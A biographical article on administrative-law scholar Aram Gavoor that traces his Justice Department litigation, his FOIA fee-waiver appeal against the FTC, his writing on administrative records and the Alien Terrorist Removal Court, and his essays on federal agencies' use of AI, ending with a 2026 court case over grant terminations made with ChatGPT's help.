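# Aram Gavoor: from Justice Department litigator to associate dean at GW Law

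## Government lawyer, 2006 to 2021

Aram A. Gavoor is an American lawyer and scholar of administrative law, the law governing how public agencies make decisions and how courts review them. He is an associate professor and associate dean at George Washington University Law School (GW Law) in Washington, DC, where he founded and directs a clinic on administrative law and appeals. He worked for the US Justice Department from 2006 to 2021, apart from two years at a nonprofit that sued federal agencies. He began publishing on artificial intelligence in 2021, the year he left the department.

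Much of the public record of this career comes from Gavoor himself. GW Law's website holds two versions of his CV, which differ in places, including his current title. The autumn 2025 version lists him as Associate Dean for Academic Affairs since November 2021, and the school's biography page, *Aram A. Gavoor*, gives the same title. The 2026 version lists him as Associate Dean for Faculty Affairs since November 2022. The title may have changed, but the 2021 start date is probably right, because he left the Justice Department in November 2021 and the 2026 version shows no job for the year in between.

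He is also a professor by courtesy at the university's public policy school. The GW Competition & Innovation Lab's *Aram Gavoor* lists him as a senior fellow there. Since July 2025 he has been a voting public member of the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work and recommends better procedures.

His first degree, from the University of Michigan in 2003, was in Arabic, Armenian, Persian, Turkish and Islamic studies. That summer he interned with Senator Chris Dodd of Connecticut through a program described in the Armenian Assembly of America's *Armenian Assembly Board Member Aram Gavoor Awarded Prestigious George Washington Law School* (2017). He earned his law degree at GW in May 2006. In May 2007, seven months after joining the Justice Department, he earned a Master of Laws at Georgetown with an emphasis on international law.

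### Defending immigration agencies

Gavoor started in October 2006 as a trial attorney in the Office of Immigration Litigation, part of the Justice Department's Civil Division, which represents the federal government in non-criminal cases. The division's lawyers often defend agencies sued over a regulation or a refused benefit. The Office of Immigration Litigation, which dates from 1983, handles the division's immigration cases nationwide. It also brings cases, which according to *4-7.000*, the immigration chapter of the department's manual for litigators, include suits to strip people of citizenship and to penalize employers. Gavoor reports doing both kinds of work.

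Many of the suits he defended came under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how US federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. A person harmed by an agency's final decision can sue the agency, and there is usually no trial. The judge normally works only from the administrative record, the materials the agency had before it when it decided. The judge reviews whether the agency stayed within the law, followed the required procedure and had reasons that the record supports, not whether it made the best decision available. If the agency fails this test, the judge usually remands the decision, which means sending it back for more explanation or a new decision, and may also cancel it in the meantime. After a remand, the agency may reach the same decision again with better reasons.

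*Nio v. Department of Homeland Security*, a case with no visible link to Gavoor, illustrates the role of the record. According to a summary by Midpage, a legal research service, immigration officials had decided to wait for a military suitability finding before ruling on naturalization applications. Government lawyers defended the wait as a way to obtain adverse information from the Defense Department. The court found that the record contradicted this. An unfavorable finding led to a type of discharge that the agency already treated as disqualifying, so waiting added nothing to the investigation. The court struck down the requirement as arbitrary.

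Government lawyers prefer arguments that remove part of a dispute before a court has to decide it. Gavoor's old office reported several in the Justice Department's *Immigration Litigation Bulletin* (2015), which it was making against a group of states that had sued over DAPA, President Obama's plan to defer deportation for some parents. The government argued that the states lacked standing, meaning they had no injury of the kind that lets a plaintiff into court, and that the APA gave them no right to review. It also argued that, even if the APA did, the plan was exempt from the act's requirement to publish proposed rules and take public comments.

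Standing was also the issue in one of the few reported cases where Gavoor's name is easy to find. The docket in Justia's *Sunil Kurapati, et al v. U.S. Bureau of Citizenship and, et al* (2013) lists him as counsel for every government defendant, from US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides visa petitions and citizenship applications, to the director of the FBI. Kurapati, an Indian national, had completed the first steps of employment-based immigration through a company called Worldwide and then moved to a new employer. According to Midpage's *Sunil Kumar Kurapati v. U.S. Bureau of Citizenship and Immigration Services* (2014), USCIS then moved to revoke Worldwide's petitions over an alleged misstatement by the company. Worldwide no longer existed, so only Kurapati could reply. USCIS revoked the petitions and denied him and his wife permanent residence.

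The agency's appeals office said its regulations gave a worker in Kurapati's position no standing to object, because the employer was the petitioner. A federal court in Florida dismissed the couple's suit because of the same regulation, and Gavoor's side defended the dismissal on appeal but lost on standing. In September 2014, according to Justia's *Kurapati, et al. v. USCIS, et al* (2014), the appeals judges held that a rule about who may contest a decision inside the agency does not determine who may sue in court, and that the revocation had injured the couple. USCIS asked for a rehearing on a different question, how to read a statutory provision that affected the court's jurisdiction, and in December the Eleventh Circuit (2014) accepted the government's interpretation. Gavoor had left the department that March, so he can only have been involved in the earlier stages.

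Throughout Gavoor's years in government, it was easier for agencies to win arguments about what a statute means than it is now. Under Chevron deference, named after a 1984 Supreme Court decision, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so a government lawyer did not have to show that the reading was the best one. Immigration law relied heavily on this deference. In an October 2012 bulletin, the Justice Department (2012) discussed a Ninth Circuit decision that rested on the status of the Board of Immigration Appeals, the department's own appeals body, as the authoritative interpreter of ambiguous immigration provisions.

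The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, and judges now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. The major questions doctrine had already limited agencies' power to interpret statutes in the largest disputes. It requires an agency to show clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political importance, so an unclear statute in those cases counts against the agency rather than for it. The Court applied the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA*, a 2022 case about power plants. Gavoor had left government by then, and he spoke about the decision at an energy lawyers' conference that October.

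### Cause of Action and the fee waiver case

In March 2014 Gavoor left government to become senior counsel at Cause of Action, a Washington nonprofit, later called the Cause of Action Institute, that represents people in suits against federal agencies. InfluenceWatch's *Cause of Action Institute* dates the organization to 2011 and lists access to government documents, whistleblower cases and challenges to regulations among its work. By his account, Gavoor spent his two years there leading APA and constitutional suits against agencies and overseeing investigations into government waste, fraud and abuse. In 2024, long after he had left, the group celebrated the end of Chevron on its website as a victory for fishermen.

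The "private practice" mentioned in his official biographies probably refers to these years. The phrase appears in GW Law's biography and in the Judicial Nomination Commission's *Aram A. Gavoor*, a profile from his later time at the Justice Department. It normally suggests a firm with paying clients, but neither CV lists a law firm, and the only employer in them outside government and the universities is Cause of Action.

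The best-documented case of his career, *Cause of Action v. Federal Trade Commission*, comes from this period. It began as a dispute over search and photocopying fees. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, and agencies may charge for finding and copying them. A requester can avoid the charges if disclosure serves the public interest, and "a representative of the news media" pays only for duplication. Merrick Garland (2015), then chief judge of the federal appeals court in Washington and later Attorney General, recounted in *Cause Action v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* that the group was two weeks old when it asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for records about the agency's guides on product endorsements. The group sought both waivers. The FTC refused, gave it 100 pages free under a standing rule and withheld the rest pending payment.

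The FTC treated a request about its handling of fee waivers the same way. In January 2012 the group filed again, repeating its earlier request and also asking for the records behind the refusals it had received. The FTC set aside the repeated part as a duplicate. For the rest, it found 95 pages, withheld 16 and released the others for free. It then said the fee waiver question was moot because there was no longer any fee to waive.

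That last step mattered because, if the third request was moot, the courts would judge the group on its thin early record instead of having to consider the full one. In its earliest request, the group had offered little beyond its nonprofit status, and an official could fairly doubt that it would publish anything. By the third, it had sent seven letters in all, described a newsletter, a website and two planned reports, and pointed to nearly twenty articles in other outlets that featured its work.

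Gavoor did not start the case, which the group had filed in May 2012 and lost in the district court, but his name is listed first on the reply brief of September 2014. In *Reply Brief for Plaintiff-Appellant Cause of Action*, Gavoor, Valvo and Massari (2014) concentrated on the FTC's definition of news media, which covered only bodies "organized and operated to publish or broadcast news to the public." They traced that wording to White House budget office guidelines of 1987, which the FTC adopted in 1992. In 2007 Congress wrote its own definition into FOIA, adopting an appeals court's test and a Defense Department provision on "alternative media" but omitting the "organized and operated" phrase. They argued that when Congress picks some items from a familiar set, a court should infer that it dropped the others on purpose, so a regulation that kept the phrase contradicted the statute and was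 void.

The FTC answered that the group had not raised this argument in the lower court and that the regulation had made no difference. Gavoor and his colleagues quoted the group's earlier letters, in which it had insisted that the statute overrode the regulation. They also pointed out that the FTC, which had quietly updated its rule in March 2014, was still telling the appeals court that a news organization must be "especially organized" around publishing. The reply was good legal work because it used the FTC's own brief as evidence that the agency was still applying the old test.

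Gavoor argued the appeal on January 13, 2015. The hearing lasted almost 80 minutes, well past its allotted time, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Reporters Committee argues for broad definition of 'news media' in FOIA fees*. The committee, a legal aid group for journalists, supported Cause of Action as a friend of the court. Garland pulled up one of the group's cited articles on his courtroom laptop and pressed Gavoor to explain why it did not count.

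In August the court ruled that the third request was not moot and sent the fee question back for reconsideration on the entire administrative record. It also revised the standards for fee waivers. According to Midpage's summary of *Cause of Action v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), a requester seeking the public-interest waiver needs to reach only a reasonably broad audience of interested people, not the public at large, and the "organized and operated" test does not apply to the news-media waiver. Gavoor's side won the legal argument and a reconsideration, but not the waiver itself.

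On the morning of the hearing, Cause of Action had made a harsher charge, accusing the FTC of using fees to reward friends and punish critics. It noted that the agency had granted waivers to the AFL-CIO and the Environmental Defense Fund. The court also did not endorse that charge, and based its rulings on the statute and the record.

In Cause of Action's *Federal Court Limits Agency Abuse of News Media Requesters*, the group's director, who had every reason to praise the decision, called it the most significant for the news media in over a quarter-century. Mondaq's more sober *DC Circuit Clarifies Public Interest and News Media Fee Waivers Under FOIA* described it as the first ruling on the issue in more than two decades and said it would make fee waivers harder to refuse. According to the 2025 version of Gavoor's CV, Garland named it among his ten most significant opinions when the Senate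 considered him for Attorney General.

### National security work and temporary assignments

Gavoor returned to the Office of Immigration Litigation in May 2016. In April 2017 he became Senior Litigation Counsel and Senior Counsel for National Security. He held a top-secret clearance in that role, and he says he supervised the work of ten attorneys. That July he and three colleagues published "Civil Immigration Enforcement in National Security Cases" in a Justice Department bulletin for federal prosecutors.

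Over the next four years, Gavoor spent much of his time on details, which are temporary assignments during which a civil servant keeps the permanent job. He describes all four of his details as "career-status," which distinguishes them from political appointments. Almost all the information about his work on them comes from his CV.

The first, from July 2017 to April 2018, was at USCIS, the agency he had defended in *Kurapati*. He advised its chief counsel on defending APA and national security cases, and he claims in the 2026 version of his CV to have had a key role in managing an office of 275 attorneys. He then moved to the White House's Domestic Policy Council, where he worked until November 2018 on subjects ranging from prison reform to intelligence. While he was there, the government removed Jakiw Palij, a former guard in the Nazi SS, to Germany. A human rights section of the Justice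 Department commended Gavoor for what his CV quotes as a "pivotal role" in the diplomatic and operational coordination. GW Law's biography also records the commendation.

From May to November 2020, Gavoor was counselor to the administrator of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the unit of the White House budget office that reviews executive branch regulations before agencies issue them. OIRA can question drafts, circulate them to other agencies and send them back. It also approves the forms and surveys agencies use to collect information from the public, and coordinates federal statistical practice and privacy policy. Gavoor ranked third in the office and worked with agencies' general counsels on the administration's regulatory reforms. At OIRA he saw regulations while agencies could still change them, whereas litigators usually encounter them after they have harmed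 someone. That experience may have led to his 2021 proposal to give OIRA a role in federal AI, though no statement from him making that connection has been found.

On his last detail, from November 2020 to April 2021, he worked in the Civil Division's front office as senior counsel to the assistant attorney general who heads the division. The detail spanned the change from the Trump to the Biden administration. He served as the office's administrative law expert, coordinated litigation across the division's branches and represented the department at White House policy meetings.

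The Judicial Nomination Commission's profile credits Gavoor with over one hundred district court cases and appeals, counting his time outside the department. In his 2026 CV, he reports cases in 30 of the 94 federal district courts and 7 of the 12 regional courts of appeals. The only case he names as his own in either CV is the FTC appeal. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Cases for Aram A. Gavoor* lists 17 in which he appears as a government attorney, among them suits by the ACLU and the NAACP against the Department of Homeland Security. The list may not be fully reliable, because it includes *Arpaio v. Obama*, which it dates to 2014 and 2015, when he was working for Cause of Action. There is better evidence for *Dar v. Olivares*, where the court's opinion (Dowdell 2013) names him as counsel for immigration officials in Oklahoma who were seeking judgment without a trial.

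Gavoor reports that the department gave him the Attorney General's Award for Distinguished Service in 2019, the Civil Division's Special Commendation Award three years in a row from 2018, and a Gears of Government award in 2020. The Armenian Bar Association named him to its "20 Under 40" list in 2019, and the *National Law Journal* included him in its list of rising stars in 2021.

By then he was also teaching the APA to other government lawyers, having lectured at department training sessions since at least November 2017, while teaching part-time at GW, as he had since 2008. In 2021, according to the newer CV, he designed and produced the department's training program on administrative law litigation at the request of its political leadership, and "co-led the development" of that year's edition of its APA litigation monograph. In the older CV he says only that he "co-edited" the monograph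 and doesn't mention the program. His own lecture at the training, on October 13, 2021, was about standards of review, which determine how closely a court may scrutinize an agency's decisions. He left the department the following month.

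## Teaching and administrative law scholarship, 2008 to 2026

Gavoor first taught law at Georgetown, as a teaching fellow in January and February 2007, while finishing his master's degree. He and a deputy solicitor general, one of the government's senior Supreme Court lawyers, taught a one-credit seminar called Law in a Global Context. GW hired him as a part-time lecturer in December 2008, and he taught there alongside his legal work for most of the next thirteen years.

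The newer CV on GW Law's website lists Gavoor as a full-time visiting associate professor from August 2017 to July 2019. It also lists him in his Justice Department post throughout that period, and on assignment to USCIS and then the White House until November 2018. GW Law's biography page confirms the visiting job and calls it term-limited, but does not explain how he combined it with his government work. Perhaps "full-time" described the type of faculty appointment rather than his hours, and he taught around his government work. He returned to part-time lecturing in August 2019.

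On December 14, 2021, the Armenian Assembly of America's *Assembly's Aram Gavoor Appointed GW Law School's Associate Dean for Academic Affairs* (2021) announced that the school had recently appointed him. This confirms that his deanship began in 2021, not in November 2022 as the newer CV states.

The title in the newer CV, Associate Dean for Faculty Affairs, is also doubtful. George Washington University's *GW Law Associate Dean Elected to Governing Council of ABA* (2024), a news release from that August, called him associate dean for academic affairs. The press office used the same title two years later, in a July notice, George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). That notice also calls him a professorial lecturer, the part-time rank, a year after he became an associate professor, so the press office is not always up to date. Even so, he is unlikely to have held the Faculty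 Affairs title since 2022.

Associate deans usually come from a school's permanent faculty, but Gavoor became a dean before joining it. The newer CV lists no professorial title for him between his arrival as dean and July 2025.

### Courses and the clinic

For years Gavoor taught Constitutional Law II, Administrative Law, National Security Law and Federal Courts, a course largely about which disputes federal judges may hear. By August 2024 he had taught Administrative Law for ten years. The graduating classes of 2017 and 2020 gave him the school's Distinguished Adjunct Faculty Teaching Award. He held an adjunct, or part-time, post both times.

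His only current course is the Administrative Law, Issues and Appeals Clinic, which he founded and has directed since August 2024. Students in a law school clinic do real legal work under a teacher's supervision. One example is probably a friend-of-the-court brief filed in the Supreme Court in February 2026 in *King v. United States*. It was filed on behalf of Steven Schooner, a GW scholar of government contracts, and supports the side that asked the Court to take the case. The publication list in GW Law's *Gavoor, Aram A* (2022, since updated) names Gavoor, Schooner and five other people on the brief. The five may be clinic students, but the list does not give their roles.

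In the month he became the clinic's director, he was elected to a three-year term on the governing council of the administrative law section of the American Bar Association (ABA), the largest national lawyers' organization.

### Early articles

The earliest articles in Gavoor's CV date from 2015, when he was at Cause of Action. "Snap: How the Moral Elasticity of the Denaturalization Statute Goes Too Far" is about the law that lets the government take citizenship away from naturalized immigrants. The title is surprising because the Justice Department office he had left brought such cases, and he went back to it the next year. Another 2015 essay discusses *Chaidez v. United States*. In that 2013 case, the Supreme Court refused to let immigrants with older convictions benefit from its ruling that defense lawyers must warn clients about deportation.

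His next two articles were about public access to government. "Public Participation in Nonlegislative Rulemaking" (2016) concerns guidance and similar documents, which agencies can usually issue without asking for public comment. "Oversight of Oversight" (2017) proposes reforms to the Freedom of Information Act, the statute at issue in his appeal against the FTC. He wrote all four pieces with co-authors. Since 2020 he has written most often with Steven Platt, his co-author on five articles.

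### The administrative record and the census case

"Administrative Records and the Courts" (2018) is about the record that judges use in APA cases. The APA requires courts to review "the whole record" but does not define it, and the agency being sued compiles it. A challenger who suspects something is missing can ask the judge to order the agency to add documents it considered but left out. Getting evidence from outside the record, such as testimony about an official's motives, is much harder. Since the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*, it has generally required a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior.

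A year after the article came out, the Supreme Court decided a case that depended on these rules. In March 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. States and advocacy groups sued. Ross then added a memo to the record, disclosing that he had considered the question before the Justice Department requested it, and that he and his staff had asked whether the department would make the request. The trial judge ordered the government to complete the record and allowed the challengers to question officials.

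In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the judge had allowed the questioning too early, but that material later added to the record justified it. The Court found, five to four, that the voting rights explanation was contrived, and sent the decision back to the Commerce Department.

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, agreed with the parts of the ruling that favored Ross and dissented from the rest. He objected that the Court had never struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. According to Gavoor's CV, footnote 5 of Thomas's opinion cites "Administrative Records and the Courts". The CV does not give the point that the article supported, but it was probably a limit on looking beyond the record, since one of Thomas's main complaints was that the Court had done so.

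Three justices cited Gavoor's article in an opinion that does not bind lower courts, and in which they disagreed with the majority about whether judges could look into Ross's motives. GW Law's biography and the 2021 and 2024 announcements generously credit the citation to the Supreme Court. The citation does show that the article reached the justices in one of the most important administrative record cases in decades.

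Gavoor and Platt returned to the subject in "Administrative Records After *Department of Commerce v. New York*" (2020). By then, lower courts had to decide whether the census ruling was a response to unusual facts or had made it easier to challenge any agency's stated reasons. The answer matters to government litigators because a judge who allows evidence from outside the record may also let the other side question senior officials under oath.

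### Regularity, investigations and delay

Thomas also complained that the majority had ignored the presumption of regularity, which is the subject of Gavoor and Platt's "In Search of the Presumption of Regularity" (2022). Under this presumption, courts assume that officials have done their jobs properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. A judge will therefore normally accept an agency's word that the record it has filed is complete. The presumption saves courts from investigating every routine act of government, but it also protects officials who have something to hide, because challengers often cannot get the evidence they need to overcome it until they have overcome it.

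Gavoor and Platt's "Administrative Investigations" (2022) examines an earlier stage of an agency's work. Many agencies can demand documents and testimony without first asking a judge. If the recipient refuses, a court will usually enforce the demand as long as the inquiry is within the agency's powers and the material is relevant and described clearly enough. Because review under the APA generally has to wait for a final decision, a company can spend years and a lot of money responding to an investigation that never produces anything it can challenge.

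In November 2021, Gavoor spoke at the national convention of the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group, about how agencies open, conduct and close investigations. He spoke on the same topic at an ABA conference in 2022. In December 2025, he and Kazia Nowacki published an opinion essay, "Making Agency Investigations More Effective and Transparent", in *The Regulatory Review*. The title suggests he wants to improve investigations rather than simply restrict them.

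"Agency Delay and the Courts" (2025), also with Platt, is about agencies that fail to act. The APA lets a court compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed, but only a specific action that the law requires. The court can order the agency to make a decision but normally cannot tell it what to decide. To judge whether a delay is unreasonable, many courts use a test from a 1984 appeals court case about telecommunications. They consider any deadline set by Congress, the harm to the people waiting and the agency's competing priorities. That last factor often helps the government, because moving one applicant to the front of the line makes the others wait longer. People waiting for visas and citizenship bring many of these suits, so Gavoor would have known the problem from his years defending immigration agencies.

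Gavoor drew even more directly on his old job in a 2023 article with Platt about the Justice Department's dealings with the rest of the executive branch in APA litigation. That year he published a solo essay on the special treatment of international trade cases, a subject he had discussed at the Court of International Trade's judicial conference in October 2022. He also wrote an opinion piece for *The Hill* on the possible outcomes of the investigations into classified documents.

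In April 2024 he spoke on a panel called "In a World Without Deference?" at a New Civil Liberties Alliance conference. The group was then asking the Supreme Court to overrule *Chevron*, which the Court did that June.

### The Alien Terrorist Removal Court

"The Forgotten FISA Court" (2020), which Gavoor wrote with Timothy Belsan, is about the Alien Terrorist Removal Court, which had never heard a case. Congress created the court in 1996 to deport suspected terrorists without revealing secret evidence. The title refers to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA Court, which approves surveillance in national security cases and was the model for the removal court. The Chief Justice assigns five federal district judges to the removal court, each from a different judicial circuit. All five current judges also serve on the FISA Court.

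According to the Alien Terrorist Removal Court's *About the Court*, the Attorney General starts a case with a sealed application. One judge decides whether the government has correctly identified the person as an alien terrorist and whether ordinary deportation would put national security at risk. If both are true, the judge holds a public hearing where the person can have a lawyer and the government has the burden of proof. The government must normally provide an unclassified summary of its secret evidence that is good enough for the person to prepare a defense. Either side can appeal the result to the federal appeals court in Washington.

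The government gets substantial advantages in return for appearing before an independent judge. It only has to show that its case is more likely true than not. Sneed noted in *This court was created 30 years ago and never heard a case* that the immigrant cannot apply for asylum or ask the judge to exclude illegally obtained evidence. Only permanent residents are entitled to a special attorney, who can see and challenge the classified material but cannot discuss it with the client.

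Former officials and scholars give several reasons why the court sat idle for thirty years. Andrew Arthur, who oversaw terrorism cases at the old immigration service, told Sneed that the ordinary deportation process protected classified information well enough. He also said that any use of the new court was bound to lead to a constitutional challenge that would reach the Supreme Court. Steve Vladeck, a Georgetown law professor, put more weight on the constitutional problem, arguing in *The Alien Terrorist Removal Court's First Case* (2026) that deporting people on evidence they never see raises severe due process questions, and that these were almost certainly a big part of the reason. The two accounts are compatible, since the government had little reason to risk losing a major constitutional case when it could deport the same people another way.

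The Trump administration took that risk on July 15, 2026. The Justice Department's public filing was one page long. It did not name the person or describe the alleged conduct, according to Axios' *Trump DOJ's new deportation path* (2026). After a hearing the next day, Chief Judge Joan Ericksen questioned how the alleged acts fitted the parts of the law the government had cited. She gave the government time for "more thoughtful consideration".

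When reporters needed someone to explain the court, the university offered Gavoor. Bloomberg Law, CBS News, Lawfare, *El País*, *Mother Jones* and the *New York Sun* quoted him, according to GW Law. In remarks to Bloomberg Law, reprinted in Praise Charlotte's *Trump Admin Seeks To Utilize 'Alien Terrorist Removal Court'*, he compared the government's move to "stepping into a car that has never run" since it left the factory. He added that the judges would want to get things right because the case was "a series of firsts". He did not say in these remarks whether the court was constitutional or whether the government should use it.

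The first public hearing, on July 30, supported the comparison. Beck (2026) wrote in *Dispatch* that a dial tone rang through the courtroom and that the judge warned of possible "moments of ineloquence". The respondent was Nazira Haji Zada, a 47-year-old Afghan citizen and permanent resident whom the FBI had arrested in Texas two days earlier. The government alleged that she had pledged loyalty to the Islamic State and supported her son and son-in-law's plan for an attack on Election Day 2024.

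Her lawyers said the government did not intend to show them the classified evidence. Ericksen replied that she would presume they could see it unless the government gave her a strong reason why they should not. When one of the lawyers mentioned the law review articles on the court, Ericksen said she had probably read the same ones, because there were not many. George Washington University's press office called Gavoor "a leading authority on the court" in its *Media Tip Sheet* of August 11, 2026. The office was promoting its own professor, but the description is fair given how few articles there are on the subject.

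The press office sent that notice after the court canceled a hearing on Haji Zada's release amid a dispute over the classified evidence. A month later, on September 11, the Justice Department announced her deportation and said she had waived her right to challenge her detention and agreed to leave (Tucker and Kunzelman, 2026, *Afghan woman whose case was the first for a long-dormant court*). Court records showed that she had conceded to being an "alien terrorist" (NPR, 2026, *Alien Terrorist Removal Court deports legal US resident to Afghanistan*). Her lawyers said she was not endorsing the court's legitimacy by consenting. Because she agreed to go, her case is unlikely to produce the appeal over secret evidence that Arthur had expected.

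## First writing on artificial intelligence, 2021 to 2024

Gavoor's first publication on AI came out in July 2021, four months before he left the Justice Department. He wrote *A Structural Solution to Mitigating Artificial Intelligence Bias in Administrative Agencies* with Raffi Teperdjian, an attorney at Ropes & Gray who had a law degree from GW and an undergraduate degree in computer information systems and finance. The paper covers federal agencies' use of AI in their own work, such as deciding cases, writing regulations and managing grants. It excludes military and national security uses, which have separate guidelines.

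### Bias in agencies' own AI

They worried that agencies were adopting AI quickly, that nobody in government had a full list of the systems, and that some systems might be biased. A machine learning system makes predictions from patterns in past data, so it can learn past discrimination. One of their main examples was a tool Amazon had built to rate job applicants, which favored men because of its training data. Amazon removed explicit mentions of gender, but the tool still drew on words that appear more often in men's resumes, and the company eventually dropped it. An agency that made the same mistake could violate the Constitution as well as discrimination statutes, and might affect far more people.

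Gavoor and Teperdjian also pointed out that a system can change after an agency approves it. The Securities and Exchange Commission was predicting fraud from past referrals to its enforcement branch, and new referrals could alter the model. Any public comments made before the agency adopted it might then no longer apply. The law can change as well. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that the federal ban on sex discrimination in employment covers sexual orientation and gender identity, and agencies would have to adjust any AI system that made decisions under that law.

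They took their figures on agencies' use of AI from *Government by Algorithm*, a 2020 report for the Administrative Conference, the advisory agency Gavoor later joined. They wrote that nearly 45% of federal agencies had used AI or machine learning, and that Stanford computer scientists had rated only 12% of agencies as highly sophisticated users. The 45% is a share of the agencies surveyed and includes those that had only experimented with AI. The 12% is probably a share of AI applications rather than of agencies, because the report counted applications when it assessed agencies' technical methods.

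Another figure in the report supported their case better. For 61% of the applications, the researchers could not tell from public documents exactly what methods the agency was using. David Freeman Engstrom, the report's first-named author, later wrote in *The Automated State* (2024) that earlier technologies had also raised concerns about bias, error and the difficulty of overseeing systems that agencies buy from outside.

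The researchers had suggested several reforms, including a new AI oversight board and what they called benchmarking, in which an agency continues to decide a random sample of cases without AI and compares the results. Gavoor and Teperdjian supported benchmarking but thought a new board was unnecessary and wanted to give its job to two existing White House offices. The Office of Science and Technology Policy would set policy, including technical and anti-bias standards, and OIRA would coordinate quality control across the agencies. The president could arrange this by executive order or memorandum, without waiting for Congress.

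The idea was practical because OIRA already questioned agencies about their draft regulations and published some of the changes it obtained. But an agency can buy or build an AI system without writing a regulation, so OIRA would have needed another way to find out about these systems. In December 2020, President Trump had ordered agencies to list their AI uses. Gavoor and Teperdjian cited an expert who doubted that the White House budget office had the resources to document them all. They also accepted that OIRA would have to hire data scientists and engineers.

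Later administrations kept policymaking in the White House but left most of the checking to the agencies. In March 2024 President Biden's budget office told agencies to appoint chief AI officers, publish yearly inventories of their AI uses and test systems that could affect people's rights or safety. An agency's own AI officer could waive the testing rules. The second Trump administration replaced this guidance in 2025 but kept the AI officers and the inventories. Neither administration gave OIRA the central role that Gavoor and Teperdjian had proposed.

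While Gavoor was at OIRA in 2020, the budget office was working on guidance about regulating AI. It issued the guidance that November, and he and Teperdjian later cited it. There is no evidence that he worked on it. Their essay called OIRA's staff "among the most professional in government", while the author note identified him only as a GW lecturer. His time at OIRA more likely explains the essay's remedy than his interest in AI, which may owe as much to Teperdjian's background in computing. OpenAI released ChatGPT more than a year after the essay, so his interest was not a response to it.

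### A forecast about the courts

In his next essay on AI, *The Impending Judicial Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in the Administrative State* (2022), Gavoor predicted that if the White House and Congress did nothing, judges might set the rules themselves by remanding decisions that the administrative record could not explain. He compared this with the aftermath of *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*, the Supreme Court's 1971 decision on administrative records.

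In that case, opponents of a planned highway through a Memphis park challenged the Transportation Secretary's approval of federal money for it. Congress had prohibited such routes if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. The secretary had not explained why there was none, and the government defended him in court with affidavits written for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court rejected these as after-the-fact justifications and sent the case back for review on the full record. It said the judge could question the officials who had made the decision if the record did not explain it. The ruling gave agencies a strong reason to record their reasoning when they made decisions, even everyday ones, for which the APA requires very little procedure.

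The same thing could happen with AI. In a hypothetical case, a farmer applies to a federal agency for disaster relief. The agency uses a company's software to score applications for fraud risk and rejects any that score above 75. Hers scores 82, and she receives a form letter. Neither Congress nor the president has required the agency to keep a copy of the model or test it for bias.

The farmer sues under the APA, and the agency gives the judge her application, the score and the letter, none of which explains the 82. The company treats the model as a trade secret and has updated it since, so the agency cannot rerun the application on the same version. If an engineer writes an affidavit about how the software works, the judge can reject it as the kind of late explanation the government offered in *Overton Park*. The judge remands the denial.

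The agency can't reject the farmer again because of her score unless it shows how the software produced that score. Its lawyers will want it to save the model version, the data and the test results for every applicant, and lawyers at other agencies will read the ruling and give similar advice. After a few such cases, agencies will have a set of AI procedures written in response to court rulings, not by Congress or the White House.

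Other writers have identified the same weakness in an agency's defense. Orbea and Froude noted in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI* that agencies must give courts a record explaining their decisions. The Center for Progressive Reform, a research and advocacy group, added that people cannot always tell how an AI model reached its result.

The agency might easily get around this, however. An official could read the farmer's application without the software and reject it for a missing document, while the agency kept using the software to score everyone else. The Supreme Court also ruled in 1978 that judges generally may not add procedures to those in the APA, so a judge can ask for a better explanation but usually cannot order an agency to keep copies of its models. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, was even more skeptical, arguing that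 neither legislation nor judicial review was well equipped to govern agencies' algorithms. He looked to rules inside the agencies instead.

The 2022 essay is more clearly linked to Gavoor's earlier work than the OIRA proposal is. He had been publishing on administrative records since 2018 and had already criticized part of *Overton Park*. In *Administrative Records After Dep't of Commerce v. N.Y*, Gavoor and Platt (2020) argued that the APA provided no basis for letting challengers go beyond the record after a showing of bad faith. In their view, the courts had invented this exception, possibly to suit their own preferences. They also reported that Justice Thomas's opinion in the census case had cited this argument. Gavoor's forecast about AI was therefore also a warning, because he thought judges had already invented some of the rules on records.

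### ChatGPT at the humanities endowment

In May 2026, a federal court in New York ruled on a case in which government staff had used a chatbot to review grants. *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, decided by Judge Colleen McMahon (2026), concerned the termination of more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Two young staff members from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had directed the terminations in spring 2025. One of them gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion, without defining the term. ChatGPT flagged projects including a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes.

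The dispute over the record went much as Gavoor had predicted. The government filed 27 documents as the administrative record, and none disclosed the use of AI. The judge found they did not explain how the government had chosen the grants. She ordered the government to complete the record and allowed the challengers to seek more evidence. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, and ChatGPT's role became known. The endowment's acting chairman, whose name was on the termination letters, testified that he had not known about it.

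The outcome differed from Gavoor's prediction. McMahon held that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority from Congress to make them. She did not decide the APA claims. Two Supreme Court emergency orders in 2025 had made it doubtful that her court could hear them, and winning them would have given the challengers nothing more. She barred the government from enforcing the terminations instead of remanding the decisions. She did not tell agencies how to test AI or document its use.

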